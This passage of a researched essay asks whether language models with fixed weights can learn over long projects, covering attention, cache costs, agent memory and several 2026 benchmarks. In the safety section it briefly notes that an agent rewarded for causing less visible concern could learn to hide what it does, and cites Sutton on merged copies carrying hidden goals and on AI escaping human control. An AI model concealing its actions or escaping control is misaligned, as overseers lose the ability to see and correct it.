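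Much of the discussion under the post concerns how many steps of thought can build on each other. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and later layers can't send their results back to earlier ones. In Byrnes's linear algebra example, the model could run out of layers before it got from matrices to eigenvectors. Writing allows more steps, because each token the last layer produces goes back into the first layer. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore carry out up to T × L steps in sequence. But one commenter pointed out that each round has to fit its results into a single token, and Byrnes doubts that the extra steps help while the weights stay the same.

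The objection is strong against imitation alone, but developers also train today's models with reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works. A model therefore doesn't have to copy how people learn. It only needs to develop its own way of learning in context, and a commenter argued that longer training tasks push models to do so. Byrnes's point about fixed weights still applies, however developers trained the model. But he leaves open whether some other training procedure could turn language models into continual learners, and he warns readers not to conclude that language models can't scale to superintelligence.

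The objection is most convincing for decades of learning in a new field, and much less convincing for a few days' project in a field the model already knows. Byrnes himself thinks that models can, without learning anything new, do software tasks that take people eight hours. He compares them to a person who has read code day and night for a hundred years and only needs to combine familiar ideas in new ways. If a harmful project is like that, his argument doesn't show that models would be unable to carry it out.

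### Companies building experiential agents

Silver and Sutton have both started companies to pursue these ideas. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that its first funding round was around a billion dollars. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab, and in the Sequoia Capital interview they mostly describe plans. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and hopes to develop much better methods of continual learning over the next couple of years. Javed says developers couldn't simply add these methods to an existing model, because a network would have to start learning how to learn at the beginning of its training.

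Javed also expects performance to get worse before it gets better, and thinks the big labs are too committed to their products to accept that. Scott Alexander expects them to be more flexible, arguing in his Astral Codex Ten post on new paradigms that they would start trying the available alternatives if progress from scaling stopped. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, whereas a lab could now give a promising new design enormous computing power very quickly.

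Javed's point about retraining from scratch suggests that the switch could still be expensive. But Sutton's position does little to support the idea that the limit will last, because he thinks current models lack something essential and is trying to build systems that have it.

### What Silver and Sutton say about safety

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experiential agents would increase some risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer chances to intervene, so it has to be more trustworthy. If it also stops thinking in human ways, people may find it harder to understand.

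Silver and Sutton also see advantages in an agent that keeps learning. It could adjust to a pandemic or work around broken hardware, while a fixed system can become badly suited to a world that has changed since its training. It could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change course. Its developers could also correct a bad goal gradually. In the standard thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, for example, signs of human concern could change the agent's reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

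The main difficulty is that an agent rewarded for causing less visible concern could learn to hide what it is doing. Correcting a goal by trial and error also works only if the early mistakes are survivable and people can still change the reward afterwards.

Finally, Silver and Sutton offer the reassurance that experience in the physical world takes time. Even an AI-designed drug needs trials that can't be finished overnight, and this may slow AI self-improvement. The delay would matter less in software or mathematics, where AI can gain experience quickly, as AlphaProof did by generating a hundred million proofs.

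Sutton raised a different danger with Patel. An AI might send out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then merge what they learned. He warned that this knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that the AI could "lose [its] mind this way". He also thinks AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed ordinary humans, and he encourages people to think positively about this. So although he has a low opinion of language models, he does not suggest that AI will remain under human control.

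## Learning inside the context window

Byrnes and Patel both doubt that temporary activity in a fixed network can substitute for durable learning. This activity consists of numbers that the model computes from the text in its context window. Engineers can calculate how much memory those numbers take up and test how much the model learns from them.

### How fixed weights use new text

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In the attention part of a layer, the model multiplies that list by three fixed tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. The key works like a label on the token, the value is the information the token can pass on, and the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at the current position. The model compares the current query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far and turns the results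 into shares that add up to one:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of a key. It then adds up the values in those proportions, Σ aᵢvᵢ, and passes the total on. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

In the pnpm example, the user's correction adds new keys and values. When the model is about to write an install command, its query can match those keys, so the correction gets a large share of the attention and "pnpm" becomes the more likely next token. Training produced the tables that make this match possible, and the correction doesn't change them.

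A few worked examples in the prompt have a similar effect. After "Lisbon → Portugal, Nairobi → Kenya, Lima →", a model will probably answer "Peru". It already knew where Lima is, and the examples only showed it which question to answer. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) contrasts this with what it calls context learning, where the knowledge itself is new to the model.

Attention can also imitate a learning algorithm. Suppose, for example, that the context contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to predict y for a new x. An ordinary learning program would start with a weight w = 0 and change it to reduce the squared error ½Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)². One step of gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, gives w = ηΣxᵢyᵢ, where η is the step size. The prediction wx is therefore ηΣyᵢ(xᵢx).

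A simplified attention head that leaves out the exponential can use x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each ηyᵢ as a value. Its output is then Σηyᵢ(xᵢx), which equals the learning program's prediction. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, the learning program reaches w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6 when x = 3. The attention head also outputs 6, although none of its weights has changed.

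So a network with fixed weights can learn something new, but the algebra doesn't show that a large language model does this when it reads a manual. The algebra also covers only one step of learning, so Byrnes's objection about millions of successive updates still applies.

### What survives the session

The software running the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Anything the model learns during a session exists only in this cache and in the text it was computed from. The provider normally deletes the cache some time after the session ends.

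The loss can sometimes be reversed. Because the weights are fixed, running the same text through the model again produces the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences. A complete transcript is therefore enough to restore what the model had learned, as long as it still fits in the window. A provider can also save the keys and values and load them later. But many systems discard part of the text during the session, including the model's private reasoning, and the remaining text isn't enough to recover it.

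### The cost of remembering everything

For each token in the window, the cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value.

The factor of 2 is there because every token has both a key and a value. *Hy3 preview*, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per stored number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, so a million tokens take about 328 GB.

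The six months of job experience in Patel's essay would need a far larger cache. Assuming the work produces 100,000 tokens a day, which may be low for an agent that reads a lot of code, 130 working days come to 13 million tokens. The cache for them would take about 4.3 TB. Stored as plain text, at roughly four bytes per token, they would take about 52 MB.

A large cache also slows the model down, because a standard transformer reads the whole cache for every token it writes. On a server that can read 10 TB a second, each read takes 0.43 seconds, so a reply of a thousand tokens would take about seven minutes. Each assistant needs its own cache, so a firm with a thousand assistants, each six months into a different job, would need 4.3 petabytes of storage.

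Developers have found several ways to shrink the cache. The example already uses one of them, with its 8 key-value heads. In the original transformer, every query head had its own keys and values, but in many newer models a group of query heads shares one set. If 64 query heads share 8 sets, the cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. Some models store a compressed version of each token's keys and values. Others limit most layers to the last few thousand tokens, or give those layers a running summary of fixed size. If only one layer in four keeps the full history and each stored number takes one byte, the cache for the six months needs about 0.53 TB, but most layers then have only a partial record of older text.

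Providers also reuse caches. When a thousand requests begin with the same company handbook, the provider can process the handbook once and reuse the stored keys and values for the rest. This saves computation but doesn't make more room in the context window. A more radical option is to compress the context into some of the model's weights, which means changing them during use.

Context windows in 2026 still cover far less than six months. Hy3 preview has room for 256,000 tokens, about two and a half days at the assumed rate. According to Beam AI, a software vendor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1.05 million tokens, or ten and a half days. Covering six months would require a window about twelve times as long as Astra's.

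### Learning new material from the window

A model may learn little from a text even when all of it fits in the window. CL-bench, which a team from Tencent and Fudan University built and Epoch AI tracks, tests this with 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts. Experts wrote the contexts to contain material that wouldn't have been in models' training data. They altered real documents, chose very new and specialised subjects, or invented material, such as the legal system of a fictional country. The material is always in front of the model, so a failed search can't explain a wrong answer. When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks.

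When given the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average. GPT-5.1 scored highest at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. These were 2025 models, so the figures are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 would score.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Each task has 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer counts only if it meets every one. If a model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would solve only about 25% of tasks with that many criteria. This is a rough illustration because real mistakes tend to cluster, but it shows that a score of 23.7% is compatible with getting most of the details right. Even so, one missing detail can ruin a long project.

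In one such example from Dou and colleagues, the context was the manual for a fictional drone delivery system, and the user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material using a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command because it wasn't in the manual. But its safe alternative left out the airspace request that the manual required, and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination.

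Models did worst on tasks that required them to infer laws from data or reason about a simulated environment, where their average score was about six points lower than on tasks that stated the rules. Telling GPT-5.1 to reason for longer raised its overall score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Later work suggests that the information is usually in the context and the models fail to use it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task or context, most of them to an explicit statement. It also tested twelve representative methods on CL-bench and found limited gains over giving the model the full context. *From Context to Skills* (2026) had more success by turning each context into a set of written skills, which raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% and the older GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. Both models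 kept the same weights, so the gains came from better presenting what was already in the window.

The contexts in CL-bench are tidier than the information most people deal with at work. A newer companion benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*, uses 405 tasks built on everyday messages, fragmented notes and records of behaviour. Neither benchmark measures improvement over a long series of jobs, but Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, a separate benchmark with a similar name, does.

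### Why long contexts make models worse

Dou and colleagues broke down some models' results by input length, and all of those models did worse as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5's solving rate fell the most, by over 20% between the shortest and longest inputs. The lengths are uncertain because the paper labels its longest group "120K+" tokens but gives 65,000 as the maximum. Longer inputs may also come with harder tasks, so length may not explain the whole decline.

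One reason a longer context could hurt performance is that the shares of attention must add up to one, so irrelevant tokens compete with relevant ones. Suppose the one relevant token's score, the number inside the exponential in the attention formula, is 5 points higher than every other token's. Among 100 irrelevant tokens, it gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 100), or about 60% of the attention. Among 10,000, it gets about 1.5%. A model can learn to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply, but it needs training on long texts, which fits Amodei's remark about training length.

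The effect isn't always large. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI's account of its tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that a fuller window "can slightly impair performance". Losing the earlier part of the session turned out to be a much bigger problem.

### Unfamiliar games

The tests came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private to make it harder for developers to train on them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or an undo button, and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers also left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a model can't rely on its knowledge of human culture.

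Each ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels. The first is easy enough for the player to learn the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player has already learned. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as a form of continual learning. However, these lessons last only for the session.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, subject to a cap. Taking twice as many actions gives 25%, and taking ten times as many gives 1%. Later levels count more. The foundation says humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

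At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The evaluators stop a model when it has used five times as many actions as a typical person. A model that finished every level slowly, just within that limit, would still score about 4%, so these models were failing to finish most levels.

Part of the problem was how the test handled memory. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credited with solving open problems in mathematics, had scored only 7.8%. The harness (the software that connects the model to the game) deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold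 at most 42 frames.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but the foundation also found a large effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra in September.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports results for two setups. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction.

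| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% is best compared with the 0.50% from March, since both come from the semi-private games and a minimal interface that relies on the model's visible notes. Comparing the 99.9% with older scores exaggerates the progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, did this by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Even on the fairer comparison, models went from failing almost everything to scoring above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, although that estimate was for the easier public games.

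The table also shows that performance depends heavily on memory within the session. Astra did far better with its context preserved and its reasoning effort set to none than with only its notes and maximum effort. By September, a model whose weights didn't change during play was solving nearly all the games, once the software stopped discarding its earlier thoughts. This result counters a conclusion that a critic could reasonably have drawn from the March scores, that frozen models cannot adapt to new situations.

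Astra's notes give some idea of how it adapts. It invented a compact shorthand for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" records a sequence of changes to two moving parts. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, but now thinks that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

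Training on similar games could account for some of this. The foundation believes developers did something similar, deliberately or by accident, with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual colour code in its reasoning without being given it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, but a developer could still generate thousands of puzzles in the same format. Training on them would make the result weaker evidence of a general ability to adapt, though Astra would still have had to work out the rules of each private game during play.

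### From a short game to months of work

The games are very different from a job. The designers wanted people to be able to finish each game in about twenty minutes, and most take only a few minutes. Nothing happens until the player acts, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. By contrast, an employee who misjudges a client may not find out for weeks, and by then the client's needs may have changed. ARC Prize says that the benchmark "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

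*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, covers some of the distance. It let agents work on 134 real-world tasks for up to 12 hours and measured how their average performance changed. The results follow the curve

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β),

where t is the time spent, Smax is the level at which performance would eventually flatten out, tmid is the time at which it reaches half that level, and β sets how gradual the rise is. For Claude Opus 4.8, the values are 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93. That works out at about 30% after one hour, 48% after six and 51% after twelve. The model got much better during the session, but most of the improvement came early.

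If the same curve held for 1,040 hours, or six months of eight-hour days, Opus 4.8 would reach only about 55%. That is a big extrapolation from half a day, and the tasks may be as responsible for the flattening as the model is. More time also allows more attempts, so some of the early rise may come from persistence rather than learning. A twelve-hour test can't show whether a model would keep improving for months, as Patel's editors did.

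## Agents that keep notes and skill libraries

An agent working on a project too long for its context window has to store part of its experience elsewhere, usually in text files and code. The second premise of the argument from frozen weights is that such workarounds don't make up for the lack of continual learning. Several experiments from 2026 test this premise by running the same agent with and without its accumulated records.

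### One agent over three days

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its online shop to a new payment provider. The agent reads the code, changes a file and runs the tests. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to a context window that holds 200,000, the window will be full after 100 steps, which may happen on the first morning.

While it works, the agent notes in a file that refunds go through a separate service, that the test server needs a restart after every change, and that the company wants its old invoices left unchanged. When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold compacts the window's contents into a summary of perhaps 4,000 tokens. The summary will probably list the finished files and the failing tests, but it may leave out that the agent tried a simpler design and found that it charged some customers twice.

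On the second day, a new session starts, the scaffold loads the notes, and the agent continues with the unfinished files. It has already converted the same kind of record by hand three times, so it writes a script to do it, tests it, and saves it with a description of when to use it. A saved script like this is a skill, and a collection of them is a skill library. On the third day, the agent uses the script to process the remaining files in a few steps. It can reuse the script on another project next month without any change to its weights.

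Repeated compaction tends to lose details. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact has a 36% chance of surviving twenty summaries (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A note in a file avoids this because the agent doesn't summarise it again. But the agent has to recognise, when it writes the note, that a fact will matter later, and the note can go out of date. If an engineer repairs the test server on the second night, the agent may keep restarting it unnecessarily until something prompts it to check.

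### Paging, code libraries and playbooks

MemGPT, a 2023 design by Charles Packer and colleagues, is based on an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk. MemGPT uses the context window as the fast memory and outside storage as the disk. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold sends the model a warning, and the model can select important information to save. The scaffold then moves the oldest messages into storage and leaves a summary behind. The model can search for the originals later, so it can still recover a detail missing from the summary, but only if something prompts it to look.

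Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in the same year to play the video game Minecraft, stored its skills as programs. GPT-4 wrote code for a task such as making a tool, received the results of running it, and revised it until a separate check confirmed success. Voyager then saved the program in a library with a description, and later programs could call it. Code stores a procedure precisely, and checking it is easy in a game where the new tool either appears in the player's inventory or doesn't. With a weaker check, a faulty program can enter the library, and the fault then affects every program that calls it.

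*CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an agent that updated its memory after each attempt at tasks in a simulated science laboratory, such as growing a plant. On repeated trials of the same task, it scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that wrote comments on its own failures. Its memory also raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks, and further updates added 17 and 7 points, respectively. The agent improved with experience even though its underlying model was frozen, but only in a small artificial world.

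Most current skill libraries consist of text documents that describe when a skill applies, what steps to follow and what background knowledge the agent needs. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's format for these documents has become an open standard across the major agent platforms, and that one collection holds more than 200,000 skills.

ACE, short for agentic context engineering, instead keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each task. It makes small additions and edits because a model that rewrites its whole playbook every time tends to shorten it and lose details. But the playbook keeps growing, and a wrong lesson remains until something removes it.

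Even a correct lesson can do harm when an agent applies it to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) considers an agent that repairs programs and keeps all its skills in one shared memory. A rule it learned from errors at the boundaries of a loop may end up in its prompt when the problem is the order of the items. The agent therefore also has to learn which tasks each skill is for.

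### The same system with and without its past

*Continual Learning Bench*, a June 2026 benchmark that Snorkel AI built with researchers from UC Berkeley and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measures how much a system gains from experience by running it twice. In one run the system keeps everything it has accumulated, and in the other it starts from scratch on every problem. Its gain is the difference between the two scores. The second run is needed because an agent that scores well on its tenth task might have done just as well without the first nine.

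The benchmark has 301 problems in six sequences, and the problems in each sequence share regularities that a system can discover as it works. The bug-fixing sequence uses real software projects, but in the other five the designers invented or disguised the regularities so that a model couldn't get them from training. In the database sequence, for example, the system answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused, or zero if the answer is wrong. After question 20, the designers change some of the tables, so part of what the system has learned is no longer true.

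The other sequences cover five more kinds of work:

- working out which radio channels are in use, although some transmitters go silent for long periods;
- fixing bugs in two Python projects;
- estimating survival from a fictional disease, using five studies with different biases;
- playing poker against opponents with fixed habits;
- forecasting furniture sales in three cities.

Because the sequences use different scales, the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

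ĝ = (r̄_stateful − r̄_stateless) / (r_max − r̄_stateless),

where r̄ is the average score per problem and r_max is the highest possible average. On the database questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.163 when it started afresh each time and 0.375 when it kept the whole conversation in its context. The maximum is 1, so its normalised gain is (0.375 − 0.163)/(1 − 0.163), or about 25%.

That system's overall gain of 25.4% was the highest of the twelve tested. Dividing its published totals by the number of problems shows where the gain came from.

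| Sequence | Problems | Fresh start | With experience | Maximum | Headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio channels | 90 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 19 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Disease studies | 20 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Database | 40 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Poker | 120 | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |

The sales forecasts account for much of the average, which would be 16% without them. In that sequence, the system receives only one store's figures for the past year and loses older figures unless it saves them. A system with a memory can therefore fit its forecasts to several years of data, while one that starts afresh has only a single year. This advantage is real but comes partly from having more data, and may involve little improvement in forecasting skill.

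But 25.4% makes the systems look worse than they are, because no learner could reach 100%. A perfect score on the database questions requires answering every one correctly without any queries, including the first, when the system has never seen the database. The poker maximum comes from simulating an expert who knows each opponent's strategy from the start. A human score would be a fairer comparison, and Snorkel AI is still working on one for some of the tasks.

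### Plain context against memory systems

The most surprising result was how well the simplest method did. Keeping the whole conversation in view, with no special memory system, produced three of the five highest gains. The researchers tried most of the memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.4, so the comparison is fairly direct:

| Memory with GPT-5.4 | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
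| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Whole conversation in context | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with automatic compaction | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| ACE's playbook | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| A notepad the model edits itself | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Mem0 matched plain context, and the playbook and notepad did much worse. The margin of error for plain context was about nine points, so the exact order isn't reliable. The researchers also ran Codex only once. With Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code reached 23.9%, close to plain context. It also had the largest gain on the database questions, 43.6%, where the system mostly has to remember short facts about tables and columns. Different kinds of memory seem to suit different kinds of experience.

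An agent can lose much of what it has learned when it stores its experience in a memory. In the radio sequence, where the maximum total is 90 points, GPT-5.4 gained 26.4 points from its experience when it kept the whole conversation, but only 0.02 when it used ACE. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the game's basic betting unit) over 120 hands when it started each hand with no memory, but only 115 when it used its notepad. The notepad didn't hurt the other two models that used one. One possible explanation for Sonnet's loss is that the opponent changes four times during the sequence, so a note such as "This player never folds" could help for the first 20 hands but lose money soon afterwards.

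A large gain also doesn't necessarily mean good work. Sonnet 4.6 with its notepad gained the most on the disease studies, yet its final score was the lowest of the twelve. Its score without notes was so low that even this gain left it below zero.

### Wrong beliefs and unused notes

Snorkel AI and its partners found that systems often held on to early mistakes despite feedback, and sometimes overreacted to the latest result. In one sales run, the agent decided it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York, and forecast about 230 sales a year for the next five years. Its score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936. In the next round, it forecast growth from 321 to 580. The agent gave the most recent score more weight than everything before it, whereas an experienced analyst would have treated both results as evidence about one long-term trend.

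In the disease studies, an agent with a notepad failed in the opposite way. By the fifteenth study, it had seen evidence relevant to 28 groups of patients that the current data didn't cover directly. It decided that those groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the same survival estimates, which earned it almost nothing. The useful information was in its notes, but the agent didn't recognise that it applied. Asawa (2026), the benchmark's lead author, uses this example in the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* to argue that storing experience isn't enough if the system can't use it to revise its beliefs.

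The researchers also split each system's gain into two parts: the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when the system has only its older experience to go on, and the gain on later problems under the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most from earlier conditions but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with plain context showed almost the opposite pattern, with nearly all of its gain coming from repeated exposure to the same conditions. The stability–plasticity dilemma therefore also appears in systems whose weights never change.

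The benchmark's sequences contain only 12 to 120 problems, far fewer than an employee meets in six months. Its results don't cover any method that updates the weights, so they can't show whether such a method would do better. Asawa warns that longer sequences might expose weaknesses in plain context, which seems likely because a context window fills up quickly.

The models tested are also no longer the strongest. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, with no entry for GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Some figures had changed. Plain context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, now tied for the highest gain at 24.1%, and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 was ahead of plain context, 22.4% to 18.9%. That weakens the claim that simple context beats dedicated memory, though the playbook is still far behind.

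### Experience that saves time

In November 2026, Qin, Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents sequences of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, with thirty minutes for each problem. One version of each agent kept its session and files from one problem to the next, and the other started fresh each time.

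The main measure rewards finding good solutions early. It averages the best score an agent has reached so far over the 30 minutes allowed. If an agent finds a solution worth 0.8 after three minutes and nothing better afterwards, it gets 0.8 × 27/30 = 0.72. If it takes twelve minutes to find the same solution, it gets 0.48.

By this measure, all five agents benefited from their experience. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 each gained about 21 points out of 100, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained between 6 and 8, and GPT-5.4 gained only 3. But the advantage over working without experience shrank from an average of 24 points after a quarter of the time to 1.2 by the deadline, when only two agents were still doing better with experience. Opus 5's final solutions were, on average, slightly worse with experience than without it.

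Qin and colleagues also tested whether the lessons themselves mattered by comparing agents that had relevant notes from earlier work, agents that had notes shuffled between tasks, and agents that had no notes. The relevant notes changed where the agents started and how they searched, but didn't consistently improve their final results.

Experience made these agents faster but not much better. This may be partly because the problems left little room for improvement, since an agent starting fresh could usually find a good solution in half an hour. The researchers also ran most comparisons only once. Still, the result fits the payment example, where the saved script spared the agent some work it already knew how to do. Finding out whether notes can help an agent do something it couldn't do before needs a different kind of test.

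### Who writes the skill

SkillLearnBench is closer to such a test. Zhong and colleagues chose 20 tasks, including filling in court forms and checking software for known vulnerabilities, that an agent could rarely do without help but could do with the right instructions. They had models write skill files from a single example of each task, then gave the files to a fixed agent running Sonnet 4.6.

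| Skill files | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| Written by people | 74.5% |
| Written by a model in one attempt | 30.4% |
| Revised by the model after trying them out | 31.1% |
| Revised with hints from a teacher | 27.5% |
| Written through Anthropic's multi-step procedure | 27.3% |

The model-written figures are averages over six models. The jump from 10% to 75% is strong evidence that a frozen model can acquire a new ability from written instructions. But the jump is partly due to the study's design, since the researchers kept only tasks where instructions made a difference.

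The hard part is writing the instructions. The best combination of model and method closed about 45% of the performance gap between having no skill and having a human-written one, and larger models didn't reliably write better skills. Most of the model-written skills worked on some versions of a task and failed on others because they left out part of the procedure. Nearly all of them were plain prose, whereas about a third of the human-written skills came with scripts. The agent used the skills from Anthropic's procedure most often, but they were among the least successful.

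Repeated revision helped only when new information came from outside. In a longer test on office tasks, Sonnet 4.6 improved after the first revision when it reviewed its own attempts, then got sharply worse. With a teacher's hints, it improved steadily through the fourth round. However, the teacher had access to the human-written skill, and few agents in real use will have such a teacher.

This supports Patel's complaint that models don't learn from their own mistakes the way his editors did. But it also shows that one competent person can write a skill once and give it to any number of agents. The models that wrote these skills date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Some skills may also be impossible to write down, even for a capable writer.

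Even a perfect memory will produce no gain if earlier tasks contain nothing useful for later ones. *AgentCL*, another evaluation framework, therefore compares ordinary task sequences with ones deliberately designed so that earlier solutions, evidence or workflows can be reused. It covers coding, research and language tasks, and includes a memory system that filters out unreliable experiences before storing them. Continual Learning Bench similarly ensures that the problems in every sequence have something learnable in common. SkillLearnBench instead varies the details of a single task, so it tests whether a lesson applies to closely related problems and provides less evidence about distantly related ones.

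The scaffold can affect an agent's performance as much as the model does. The *Continual Learning Exam* gives agents 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, an engineer maintaining a computer chip has to find relevant bug fixes, test them, adapt them to an older design, check their security and write a notice for customers. With one chance to revise after feedback, the same six models completed an average of 28.2% of the levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw, both open scaffolds.

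The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. These scores don't measure learning directly, because no version of the agent started each task without its earlier experience. An agent also can't attempt a level until it has passed the one before, so an agent that fails one level gets no credit for the later ones.

### What a time horizon measures

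The best-known evidence that agents can handle longer work comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the model's 50% time horizon. It was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how much higher the true figure is.

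A sixteen-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled human two working days, however long the model takes. A model that completes such tasks with frozen weights has to keep track of a lot of information and recover from its mistakes, so the growth in time horizons is good evidence that frozen models can carry out substantial projects. It also supports Greenblatt's view that models were failing for reasons other than a lack of learning.

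But each of METR's tasks comes with the information needed to do it, and the model starts without any history. So the test doesn't measure learning on the job, or how performance changes from one task to the next. Two agents could both score a horizon of 16 hours even if one starts every assignment knowing nothing about the company, while the other finishes its tenth assignment in half the time of its first because it has learned the code and its colleagues' preferences.

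A time horizon also can't simply be extended to longer projects. A six-month project of 1,040 hours contains 65 pieces of 16 hours each. If each piece has a 50% chance of success and the agent can't retry, the chance of completing all 65 is essentially zero. If the agent can recognise a failed piece and try again, it needs an average of two attempts per piece, or 130 in total. This assumes that the pieces are independent and that a failure does no lasting damage.

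In the second case, a frozen model could finish the project with only a reliable list of which pieces are done, what it has decided and what has already failed. Its success depends on the quality of its checks and notes, and the systems in Continual Learning Bench had trouble with these.

### Projects that last for days or longer

AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in eleven days with one engineer supervising them. That is much longer than any session in the benchmarks, so notes and scaffolds can evidently keep a large project coherent for more than a week. However, a port suits this method unusually well, because the original program shows what the new one should do, and agents can check their notes against it when the notes are wrong or incomplete. A dangerously autonomous system would also have to manage without a supervising engineer.

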